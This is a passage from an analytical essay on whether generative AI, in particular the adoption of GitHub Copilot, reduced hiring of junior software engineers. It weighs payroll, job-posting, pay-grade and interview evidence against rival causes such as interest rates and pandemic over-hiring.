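Job postings make it possible to look at software development separately from other occupations. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) uses data from Lightcast, which collects nearly all online job postings in the United States. The paper counts a posting as junior if it asks for three years of experience or less, and senior if it asks for four or more. Its main estimate compares the year before ChatGPT's release with the year after, using about 575,000 postings.

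Postings for both junior and senior developers fell in that period, as the post-pandemic hiring boom ended. Westby and colleagues estimate that junior postings fell 14–15% relative to senior ones. For example, if a city had 100 postings of each kind and senior postings dropped to 70, junior postings would have dropped to about 60. The estimate barely changes when they account for differences between cities, job titles, company sizes and industries.

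Junior postings fell 11–13% further relative to senior ones in software development than in other computer and mathematical occupations. The balance between junior and senior postings showed no clear break in mechanical engineering, which requires similar education but more physical work. The decline was steeper among the largest fifth of employers than among the rest.

The average experience required in software postings also rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Companies might have advertised fewer jobs with junior titles, or they might have asked for more experience under the same titles.

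To separate the two, Westby and colleagues wrote the average as a sum over job titles, where *s* is a title's share of all postings and *e* is the experience it asks for:

average experience = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ

With the old mix of titles and the new requirements, the average required experience rises by about 0.35 years, compared with about 0.01 years with the new mix and the old requirements. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from employers asking for more experience under the same title. Ordinary "Software Engineer" postings account for a good deal of it.

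This makes the 14–15% figure harder to interpret. A company that used to advertise for a software engineer with three years of experience and now asks for four has moved one posting from the junior count to the senior count, though it may still hire one engineer to do much the same work. Changes like this probably account for some of the relative decline. The distinction matters a lot for forecasting how many engineers companies want, but little to a new graduate, who has one job fewer to apply for whether the advertisement disappears or its requirements rise.

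AI skills don't seem to have protected beginners. Between October 2022 and October 2024, monthly junior postings that asked for AI or machine-learning skills fell 46%, from 1,915 to 1,029, while senior ones fell 9%, from 4,338 to 3,934. (The paper gives 86.1% and 10.3%, apparently because it divided by the later count.) Westby and colleagues also conclude that the remaining junior jobs put more emphasis on communication and problem solving. They base this on a comparison with a straight-line extension of each skill's earlier trend. For interpersonal communication, that line predicted that junior postings would disappear, so almost any real figure would look like a rise.

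The main estimate also stops in late 2023, when developers had chatbots and autocomplete but not yet coding agents that could finish a pull request. So the study is good evidence that junior demand weakened early, but it doesn't cover the period after agents arrived.

### Senior engineers' share

Companies' job grades come closest to what engineers mean by "junior" and "senior". Pave, which sells software for planning pay, has data on job grades at more than 9,000 companies. Its *Artificial Intelligence Isn't Killing the Software Engineer (Yet)* (2026) covers the period from the end of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

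| Share of all software engineers | Q4 2023 | Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level grades (P1 and P2) | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| Senior grades (P5 and P6) | 9.1% | 11.6% |
| Everyone else, mostly mid-career (P3 and P4) | 68.0% | 71.7% |

In under two years, the number of entry-level engineers for every two in the senior grades fell from five to about three.

The bottom row, calculated from the other two, fits badly with Clark's picture of a barbell. The entry-level grades lost 6.2 points, of which the senior grades gained 2.5 and everyone else 3.7. The senior grades grew much faster in proportion, by more than a quarter, but the middle didn't shrink. Anthropic may differ from the average Pave client.

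A consistent set of Pave's client companies hired 9% more software engineers in 2025 than in 2024. This weighs against the idea that companies are simply replacing engineers with AI. It also means that the number of junior jobs need not have fallen as much as the junior share. Pave doesn't split the new hires by grade, so junior hiring could have fallen, or could have grown more slowly than the rest.

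The shares also don't prove that companies recruited more senior people. Engineers reach senior grades through promotion as well as hiring, so a company that hires few graduates becomes more senior anyway, as the hypothetical one did. Pave also finds that the average age of engineers is rising in software, hardware and AI work, but this would happen whether companies recruited more senior people or just hired fewer graduates.

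The evidence that demand for senior engineers has risen is weaker than the evidence that demand for junior engineers has fallen. Senior engineers have kept their jobs and make up a larger share of teams, but rising pay would be better evidence of rising demand, and in the ADP records the difference in pay is small.

### What managers say

Payroll records don't show why a manager left a job unfilled. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (who also spoke on Odd Lots) oversaw 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

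Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI. Ten were hiring more, mainly to help introduce the tools. Only two described somebody losing a job because the company eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

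Some of the changes were drastic. One company deployed an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules and cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Another decided it did not need junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. Payroll records would not capture the first company's reduction, since those reviewers were never hired.

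Interviewees in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) said that coding agents let staff in sales, operations and finance build tools that would once have needed a developer, though their accounts were not mainly about software engineers. That could reduce demand for junior developers in companies that never employed many of them. The paper also reports that many companies had cut back on contractors, especially offshore ones.

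"Two-thirds" is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy, because the researchers chose the companies for variety and all of them are paying customers of the firm that interviewed them. Managers may credit AI with a hiring freeze they would have imposed anyway, since blaming AI sounds better than admitting to weak sales. They may also prefer not to discuss layoffs. Still, the interviews provide a plausible explanation of how hiring can fall without layoffs, and it closely matches the ADP records.

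### Why the sources disagree

The different kinds of evidence count different people over different periods, so nobody should expect their percentages to match.

| Evidence | What it counts | Who is junior | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll | Full-time employees at continuing US firms | Aged 22–25 | November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Lightcast postings | Online advertisements | Jobs asking for three years of experience or less | A year either side of November 2022 |
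| Pave | Employees at its client companies, by grade | Grades P1 and P2 | Late 2023 to late 2025 |
| Anthropic's interviews | Managers' accounts | No fixed definition | 2026 |

A 25-year-old who has worked as a programmer for five years counts as junior in the payroll study but not in the postings study. Errors like this probably don't matter much when hiring is stable, but they matter more when employers start to prefer experience, because young people with experience may do well while other young people do badly.

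Payroll records are the most reliable of the four about who has a job, but the Canaries sample leaves out firms that started, closed or changed payroll provider after January 2021. The remaining firms tend to be large and added jobs about twice as fast as the US economy. If young engineers have moved to new startups, the sample includes their departures but not their new jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, which reduces this concern, though the sample still has few very small companies. It also excludes offshore contractors, whom Anthropic's interviewees were cutting.

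Job postings have always been a loose guide to hiring, and AI may be making them even less informative because it lets employers write them with little effort. Wiles and Horton found in 2025 that this can lead employers to advertise jobs they are less serious about filling.

Many other studies use résumés and online professional profiles. These cover careers over many years and often include job titles that payroll records lack. But some people never write a profile, and others leave an old job listed long after losing it. New graduates without work may hardly appear in these data. Researchers also have to infer seniority from what people write. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) uses profile data that label each role as junior or senior, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort workers by age. The two teams disagree about whether remote work accounts for much of the decline,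 perhaps partly because their data differ.

The most serious conflict is between ADP's data and the government's American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, young workers in the most exposed group fell 13.2 percentage points behind those in the least exposed group in the ADP data. In the survey they fell only 2.2 points behind, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Part of the difference may come from a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. Without weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still far smaller than ADP's.

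Almost all of the disagreement between ADP and the survey is in education, health care and public administration, where exposed young workers pull well ahead in the survey but are slightly behind in ADP. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey, although the survey's margin of error is wide, from about 7 points to 35. A large share of software engineers work in these sectors, so the doubts about ADP's figures apply more to young workers in general than to young engineers.

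## How much of the fall did AI cause?

Companies cut back on hiring young software engineers at about the time ChatGPT appeared, but much else changed in 2022. The strongest evidence on AI's role comes from a study of GitHub Copilot, the leading AI coding assistant for companies from 2023 to mid-2025. The study suggests that adopting Copilot led large companies to hire far fewer junior software engineers, but that other causes account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring overall.

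### What else changed

In March 2022 the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Software companies pay engineers today for products that may not earn money for years, so higher rates make new projects less attractive.

Companies had also hired heavily in 2021. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) tracked technical hiring at 5,414 large firms, where monthly technical hires rose that year from 2.5% to 3.0% of technical staff. The rate began to fall in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. A company that thinks it has too many engineers can reduce their number without dismissing anyone by hiring few graduates for a year or two.

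A change in US tax law the same year stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development, which made engineers more expensive in the short run. Remote work is a slower change that may also make companies benefit less from hiring beginners, who probably learn more when they sit near experienced colleagues.

Some of the fall also predates the widespread use of generative AI. Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI grew unusually fast at the start of the pandemic, then lost ground from mid-2020 onwards.

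Most of these causes would affect beginners more than experienced engineers, because a hiring freeze mainly hurts people who don't already have a job. So the payroll records, which show employment falling among young workers but not older ones, fit several explanations.

### The case for interest rates

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that interest rates are the most plausible cause of the fall and that AI has contributed little so far. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has reason to prefer this conclusion, but much of their argument rests on dates that anyone can check.

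Job postings in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March or April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out at the end of November. By June 2023, almost half of the total decline in young people's employment in software and customer service had happened. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with security guarantees for companies, until that August. Even in the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months. AI could have caused the early decline only if companies had redesigned their work around an unreliable chatbot in half a year.

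Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can look as if it targeted young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers dismiss nobody and hire nobody of any age. Everyone gets a year older, so there are no 22-year-olds left, and the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, from 400 people to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 still has 500, because last year's 25-year-olds have replaced those who turned 31.

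This is a good reason not to treat the age pattern as a distinctive sign of AI's effect, but it doesn't explain why hiring fell further in exposed occupations than in others. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to differences in industry. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with under 2% of workers in the least exposed. Postings for exposed jobs also dropped more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been responsible.

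Their most direct evidence about seniority is that junior and senior postings in the most exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing juniors, we would expect junior postings to fall further than senior ones. Westby and colleagues, also using Lightcast data, found that junior postings did fall further in software.

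Both results can be right. Iscenko and Curto Millet count all highly exposed occupations, most of them outside software. They also use Lightcast's "junior" and "senior" labels, which Lightcast infers from job titles and descriptions, whereas Westby and colleagues use the years of experience required in each posting. If an employer raises the experience requirement but keeps the job title, Lightcast may well label the posting as it did before.

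A technology that companies first bought in 2023 can't have caused a fall that started in spring 2022, but it could have deepened the fall later. Iscenko and Curto Millet were also responding to the first version of the Canaries study, from August 2025.

### The checks on the payroll data

In their 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the patterns they found early indicators and say they have not shown that AI caused them. They tested several of these rival causes by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed occupations again, this time adjusting for another difference between the occupations, such as how strongly each one reacts to interest rates. If the rival cause were responsible for the gap, the adjustment should shrink it.

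The table gives the gap for workers aged 22 to 25 from November 2022 to June 2026, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Adjusting for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Share of job postings offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
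| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Interest rates make almost no difference. In these data, occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates, because the most sensitive ones include construction jobs. That seems to contradict Iscenko and Curto Millet, even though both sides rely on the same study of monetary policy, by Zens and colleagues. But that study's measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects manufacturing and construction, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected software companies. The later timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening until at least June 2026, even as interest rates stopped rising and then fell.

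Remote work doesn't explain much of the gap either, because the gap also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate among firms with records since 2018 and cuts it by more than two-thirds among firms with records since 2021, where the remainder could easily be due to chance. One reading is that something else went wrong for graduates, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, so the unadjusted figure includes a decline that AI didn't cause. The other is that AI is best at what people learn from books and courses, so adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the unadjusted 18 points and the adjusted 9 as the ends of a range. Occupations with few graduates also show a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs, so a problem confined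 to graduates can't fully explain the decline.

The older trend also weakens the result, but less than it first appears to. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the pandemic boom, returning the exposed occupations to roughly where they had started by November 2022. If the decline had only been a reversal of the boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points.

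Exposed young workers also lost the most ground, about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most, and the least in the states where people use it least. This is consistent with AI contributing to the fall, but states with heavy Claude use probably also have large technology industries, which had other reasons to cut back.

All of these checks compare occupations. Software developers differ from dishwashers in so many ways that no list of adjustments can cover them all. It would be better to compare similar companies, some with AI tools and some without.

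### A natural experiment with Copilot

Comparing companies is also difficult because they choose whether to buy AI. In Raymond and Dillon's data, the firms that eventually adopted Copilot were larger, more technical and growing faster than the rest before Copilot existed. They hired especially heavily in 2021 and slowed down especially sharply in 2022. Relative to the other firms, their hiring fell by about 10% after ChatGPT's release, but their headcount rose by nearly 7%. One could use these data to argue either that AI destroys technical jobs or that it creates them.

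Raymond and Dillon therefore looked for something that led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Economists call this a natural experiment because it approximates assigning Copilot to firms at random.

Raymond and Dillon used the timing of firms' GitHub contract reviews. All 5,414 firms were already paying GitHub customers before Copilot for companies launched in January 2023. At a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff must approve a new tool before developers can install it, and getting them together takes time. They already meet when the company's GitHub contract comes up for review, usually once a year, so that is an easy time to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon took the review dates from GitHub's records of December 2022, before any firm could have chosen its date with Copilot in mind. A firm with a review in February 2023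 had this opportunity eight months before a firm with a review in October.

The two kinds of firm were similar in most respects before the launch, including their industries, hiring rates and share of junior staff. But firms with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's salespeople had tended to sign the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different trends among large and small firms hardly changes the results.

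#### Working out the effect

Raymond and Dillon made two measurements four quarters after each review. Firms that had reached their review were 21.5 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Their quarterly technical hiring was also lower, by 0.073 log points. (A log point is a difference in natural logarithms. Small ones are close to percentages, so 0.073 means about 7%.)

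The 7% understates what Copilot does, because most reviews changed nothing. Of 1,000 firms that have had their review, about 215 have Copilot only because of it. The others would have bought it anyway or still don't have it. If the review affects hiring only through Copilot, those 215 firms must account for the entire drop, so the drop among them must be almost five times as large as the average. The calculation is:

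−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.340

The exponential of −0.340 is 0.71, so technical hiring was 29% lower at the firms whose review led them to adopt. The same calculation gives the figures for narrower groups.

| Hires per quarter | Effect of review on hiring (log points) | Effect of review on adoption | Ratio | Change in hiring due to Copilot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −0.073 | 0.215 | −0.340 | −29% | −61% to +9% |
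| Junior software engineers | −0.108 | 0.211 | −0.513 | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −0.034 | 0.211 | −0.160 | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +0.050 | 0.238 | +0.212 | +24% | −22% to +122% |

(Some ratios differ slightly from the division shown because Raymond and Dillon used unrounded numbers.)

The intervals are very wide because dividing by a number as small as 0.2 magnifies any error in the first measurement. Even the interval around the 40% estimate for juniors barely includes zero. The study couldn't detect an effect on hiring of experienced engineers, but it doesn't rule one out, and a fall of 15% would be fairly large.

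#### Which juniors lost out

The clearest result is about the kind of work juniors do. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read descriptions of jobs that people started before Copilot and score how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. Software engineers scored highest, at 47%, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers scored between 5% and 19%.

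After a review, estimated junior hiring fell in all four coding-heavy roles and rose in the other four. The individual estimates are noisy, but the difference between the two groups is much too large to be due to chance. Hiring of experienced workers showed no such pattern. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the coding-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption lowers this share to 52%.

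Interest rates and over-hiring don't easily explain this pattern. A company short of money would probably hire fewer junior cybersecurity engineers too. The timing of the Federal Reserve's rate increases is also unrelated to when each company meets GitHub's sales staff.

Departures didn't rise detectably, so firms adjusted by hiring less, as the payroll records also suggest. Total technical headcount barely moved in the first year. The average firm in the sample had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Raymond and Dillon measure a 7.6% drop in monthly hiring a year after the review, which amounts to about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of the technical staff.

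#### More experienced hires

Companies also became choosier about experienced software engineers. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, the experienced engineers they hired had finished their bachelor's degrees an average of 1.3 years earlier than those they would otherwise have hired, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. External hiring of experienced engineers fell by about 13%, while moves within the company didn't change detectably. Junior hires had much the same qualifications as before.

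This is the study's best support for Clark's remark about hiring people with lots of experience, but the 1.3-year figure is somewhat doubtful. It is an average over all the reviewed firms, and only about one in five of them adopted Copilot because of the review. If only those firms changed whom they hired, their new engineers would have to average six or seven extra years of experience, on top of the usual average of under nine. The online profiles behind the figure also lack a graduation date for around half of the jobs. Firms may well have moved towards more experienced people, but probably not by that much.

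#### Could the reviews have mattered in another way?

The calculation is invalid if contract reviews affect hiring for some reason other than Copilot. For example, companies might hold reviews at the time of year when they set their budgets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by looking at the same firms' reviews a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no effect on hiring.

That test is weaker than it looks, because it could follow firms for only two quarters after the earlier review, and the effect in the main study appears mostly in the third and fourth. The other test, which looked at accountants, is better. Nearly all of the firms employ accountants, who would suffer from a general freeze on office hiring, but there was no fall for them after a review. The pattern across technical roles is also hard to explain by a budget cut.

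Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Evidence that Copilot saves labour might help Microsoft sell it, though the study's design leaves less room for bias than most.

### How much of the whole decline?

Hiring also fell at firms that never adopted Copilot during the study, from 2.7% of staff per month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Some of their employees no doubt used ChatGPT, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of a third.

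Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of the decline directly. Average technical hiring in their sample fell from 55.3 people per firm per quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 16.1, or 29%. They then calculated, under three assumptions, how many more people the firms would have hired without Copilot.

| Assumption | Hires lost to Copilot, per firm per quarter | Share of the decline |
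|---|---|---|
| Every firm loses only the average effect of a contract review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Only firms that adopted because of a review lose hires | About 3 | 19% |
| Every adopter loses as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

On any of these assumptions, something other than AI caused about half of the fall or more. Raymond and Dillon say "at least half", which is reasonable as a best estimate but too firm as a lower limit. The third row depends on how strongly Copilot affected firms that adopted it without waiting for a review, which nobody knows. They might have used it more and cut hiring further, or used it to take on more projects. The estimate behind the table is also very uncertain, as the intervals above show.

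The remainder includes the effects of interest rates and over-hiring, and any effect of AI that didn't come through Copilot, such as managers hiring fewer graduates because they expect AI to improve. The calculation covers all technical hiring. Copilot's share of the decline among junior software engineers is probably larger, because its effect on them was larger, but Raymond and Dillon don't estimate that share.

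### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

Other researchers have identified AI-using companies from their job postings. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, updated May 2026), Hosseini and Lichtinger used online profiles and postings for about 281,000 US firms. They picked out postings that mentioned terms such as "ChatGPT" or "large language model", then had a language model decide whether the company was looking for someone to build AI into its own work. They counted a firm with at least one such posting as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters made up fewer than 4% of the firms but 16% of the employment.

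Junior employment followed similar trends at AI adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at the adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing faster than elsewhere, as it had for years. As in the payroll data and the Copilot study, most of the junior decline came from less hiring.

The 9% isn't comparable with the Copilot study's 40%. The 9% measures how many juniors a firm employs in all kinds of jobs, which changes slowly, while the 40% measures how many junior software engineers a firm hires in a quarter.

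The main weakness is selection, because the firms that advertise for AI specialists are unlike the rest. The table shows some of the differences.

| | Adopters | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 546 | 108 |
| Juniors as a share of employees | 41% | 55% |
| Share of juniors in highly exposed jobs | 47% | 22% |
| Share of firms in the information sector | 24% | 6% |

Technology companies that over-hired in 2021 and then stopped recruiting graduates would show the same decline even if AI had no effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger try to rule this out by comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes anything that affects the firm's whole staff, and by allowing for different trends in each industry. They also find that juniors at adopting firms didn't react more strongly to earlier interest-rate surprises. These are good checks, but comparing juniors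 with seniors can't remove the effect of a freeze on graduate recruitment, which affects only juniors. The industry categories are also broad. The information sector, for example, contains both newspapers and software companies.

The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only a small minority of them had posted an advertisement of this kind. The number of new adopters per month peaked that August and remained at about 400 through 2024. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies expected AI to reduce their need for junior staff and cut hiring in advance, since it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them later. This could be true, but their data can't test it. If so, AI caused the cuts through companies' expectations, and hiring could recover if those expectations turn out to be too high.

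Lining firms up by the date of their first AI advertisement, instead of by the calendar, partly answers the timing objection. Junior employment is then flat for the two years before the advertisement, starts to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after two years. A general slump in technology hiring would be unlikely to follow each company's date so closely. But companies choose when to advertise for AI specialists, and may do so when they are already planning to reorganise. GitHub's contract calendar was set before Copilot went on sale to companies, so the Copilot study is better evidence about cause, even though its estimates are less precise.

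### Studies that find no effect

Some careful studies find that AI has had little or no effect on employment. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish workers' use of AI to detailed job records. The estimated effects on earnings and hours were precise and close to zero, and workplaces that adopted AI neither created nor destroyed more jobs than others. Young people's employment declined in Denmark, but Humlum and Vestergaard's comparisons indicated that AI wasn't the reason. Iscenko and Curto Millet also cite a US analysis by Gimbel and colleagues, which found no visible break in overall employment trends after ChatGPT's release.

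Hosseini and Lichtinger list further null results from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Chandar and the Financial Times each found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag tried five measures of AI exposure and found statistically significant differences in unemployment with only two of them, and both differences were small.

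These findings are strong evidence against a large loss of jobs across the economy, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree hasn't happened, but weaker evidence about junior software engineers. The household survey includes few people of any given age and occupation, so its figures for 23-year-old programmers are noisy. Changes in hiring can also be too small to see in total employment. In the Copilot study, the 29% drop in technical hiring amounted to less than 0.2% of a firm's workforce per quarter.

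The Danish result is harder to explain away, because the data are detailed and Humlum and Vestergaard looked at young workers separately. Danish employers may differ from American ones, or workers' reported AI use may be a poor guide to their employers' hiring decisions. In neighboring Sweden, by contrast, Lodefalk and colleagues found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. This is much smaller than the gap in the US payroll data. AI's effect on young workers in general may be modest, and software engineers may be an unusually exposed group.

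### What the Copilot study can't tell us about agents

Raymond and Dillon's hiring data end in June 2025. During the period the data cover, Copilot mainly suggested the next lines of code and answered questions in a chat window, and developers still put changes together themselves. Anthropic launched Claude Code for companies in August 2025, and Cursor's enterprise version followed in October. The study therefore has almost no data on companies that hand whole tasks to agents.

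If software that completes lines of code can reduce junior hiring by something like 40%, agents that return a finished pull request might reduce it further, and might start to replace some of the work of experienced engineers. Raymond and Dillon mention this possibility, as well as two reasons why hiring could recover. Companies may have cut it because they expected more from AI than it delivered, and they may later run short of senior engineers because they trained so few juniors.

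The study also does not cover small or young firms. Its average firm was 47 years old and had about 8,000 employees. A startup might use cheaper software development to take on more work and hire more engineers. Some graduates whom large firms turned away may have found jobs at startups, in which case total junior employment fell by less than the study's figures suggest.

The payroll gap between exposed and less exposed young workers has kept growing since the Copilot data ended. Agents are a plausible cause, because they became much more capable over the same months and interest rates were no longer rising. But nobody has yet repeated the contract-review comparison for agents, and the payroll gap alone isn't enough to separate their effect from the slow after-effects of remote work or pandemic schooling.

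## Why might AI lower demand for juniors and raise it for seniors?

The Copilot study measured how much large firms cut junior hiring for coding-heavy work, but it can't show why they did so instead of keeping the juniors and building more software. Whether engineers lose their jobs when they become faster depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper, and on which parts of an engineer's work AI doesn't do.

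### Three forces

Suppose the online shop repeats the address-change project with AI. An agent writes the server function and most of the tests, so the project takes fewer junior hours. AI also speeds people up on the tasks they keep. But projects now cost less, so the shop may go ahead with gift wrapping and split payments, which it had put off, and those projects need engineers too. Work also moves between juniors and seniors. A senior may give the function to an agent instead of a junior and spend the afternoon checking it, while a junior with a good AI assistant may be able to do some of the design.

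Raymond and Dillon combine these forces in one identity:

hours a grade works = total software work × the grade's share of it ÷ work done per hour

None of the three quantities on the right is observable. But the total amount of software work is the same for all engineers at a firm, so it can't explain why the firm cuts junior hiring relative to experienced hiring. Among firms that hired both, a contract review lowered the ratio of junior to experienced hires by 15.5% in coding-heavy roles relative to other technical roles. A gap like this must come from the other two quantities, either because AI saves more time on junior work or because some of that work has moved elsewhere.

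Juniors can lose hours even on tasks that AI leaves to them. In the model that Hosseini and Lichtinger use, the hours juniors spend on a task they keep are multiplied by (1 + g)^(σ − 1), where g is the gain in juniors' speed and σ measures how easily a firm can replace the output of one task with more of another. In software σ is probably low, since a firm can't make up for missing tests by adding more features. If AI makes juniors 50% faster and σ is 0.5, the factor is 0.82, so the task takes 18% fewer hours. The full formula has another term, which lowers the hours further. This calculation holds the firm's output fixed, so it leaves out work on any additional software the firm might now decide to build.

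### When cheaper software creates more work

A hypothetical project needs 100 junior hours at $60 and 20 senior hours at $120, costing $8,400 in total. With AI, it needs 30 junior hours, 25 senior hours and $300 of computing, and the total falls to $5,100. Senior hours rise because seniors have to write more exact specifications and check the agents' work.

Now suppose that the price of a project falls in line with its cost, and that the number of projects customers order has a constant elasticity ε with respect to price. Orders then grow by a factor of (old cost ÷ new cost)^ε. The total hours of a grade change by:

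(new hours per project ÷ old hours per project) × (old cost ÷ new cost)^ε

If this is above 1, AI complements the grade, and if it is below 1, AI substitutes for it. So demand for a grade rises when:

ε > ln(old hours ÷ new hours) ÷ ln(old cost ÷ new cost)

For juniors, the right-hand side is ln(100 ÷ 30) ÷ ln(8,400 ÷ 5,100), or 1.204 ÷ 0.499, which is about 2.4. Demand for seniors rises even if the number of projects doesn't, because each project takes more of their time than before.

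| Elasticity of demand | Projects ordered | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 100 | 20 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 39 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 49 | 41 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 81 | 68 |
| 3 | 4.47 | 134 | 112 |

At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same $8,400 as before, but the seniors' share rises from 29% to 59% and the juniors' share falls from 71% to 35%. Junior hours would recover fully only if customers ordered 3.3 times as many projects and doubled their total spending on software.

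The example assumes that pay stays fixed. If every firm wanted twice as many senior hours, senior pay would rise, software prices would fall less, and experienced engineers would get part of the benefit as higher pay instead of more jobs. A firm that kept the savings as profit instead of lowering prices wouldn't get extra orders.

Juniors' prospects also depend a good deal on seniors' workload. If better tools for checking code cut senior time to 15 hours per project, the cost would drop to $3,900. Junior hours would then recover at an elasticity of about 1.6 instead of 2.4, but senior demand would need an elasticity of at least 0.4 to rise.

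Demand for software may not grow enough as software gets cheaper for either juniors or seniors to rely on it for jobs. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in their total use, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. This may be temporary, since people take time to discover new apps. Companies may also have decades of unbuilt internal projects, which these data leave out. But some of those projects won't go to engineers if sales and finance staff use agents to build the tools themselves.

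### What AI leaves to people

The example assumes that AI saves junior hours and adds senior ones. A common justification distinguishes codified knowledge, which can be written down and taught, from tacit knowledge, which comes from experience. New graduates mostly have codified knowledge, such as a language's syntax, standard algorithms and the documented way to use a framework. Senior engineers can also sense which designs will be hard to change in two years, often without being able to say why. A language model trained on textbooks, documentation and public code has plenty of codified knowledge, so it competes most directly with graduates. This would help explain why the gap in the payroll records shrinks so much after adjusting for the share of workers with degrees.

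*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) argues that AI differs from earlier software because it learns from examples and so acquires knowledge that nobody has written down as rules. A model that has seen millions of bug fixes probably has some of a senior's feel for suspicious code. But it can't learn from experience that left no record, such as a senior's knowledge that a company's warehouse prints labels early on Fridays.

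The Copilot results don't fit a simple decline in the value of formal education. After their contract reviews, firms hired more people with master's degrees and doctorates into experienced roles, even though graduate programs teach highly codified knowledge. Employers may have wanted abilities that the degree signals but doesn't teach. Firms also hired fewer experienced engineers from outside while internal moves held steady, which would make sense if knowing the company's own systems had become more useful.

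Raymond and Dillon prefer an explanation based on how jobs combine tasks. A junior's coding often comes in pieces that somebody can easily describe, hand over and check. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate and give to a machine because it is combined with decisions about the system's structure, judgement about the business and responsibility to other teams. Raymond and Dillon found that the gap between juniors and experienced engineers barely changes when they score the amount of coding separately for each group, so juniors aren't losing out just because they spend more of their time coding.

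Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used language models to score the tasks in 9.4 million US job postings from all sectors and found that senior postings contain more AI-exposed work, on average, than junior ones. If exposure alone determined who lost out, seniors would be at greater risk, so something else in their jobs seems to protect them, at least for now.

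### Firms as knowledge hierarchies

The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that firms are organised to save the time of people who know a lot. Less knowledgeable people take problems as they arrive and pass the ones they can't solve to more knowledgeable people, who spend their time on those exceptions. Ide and Talamàs add AI to this model.

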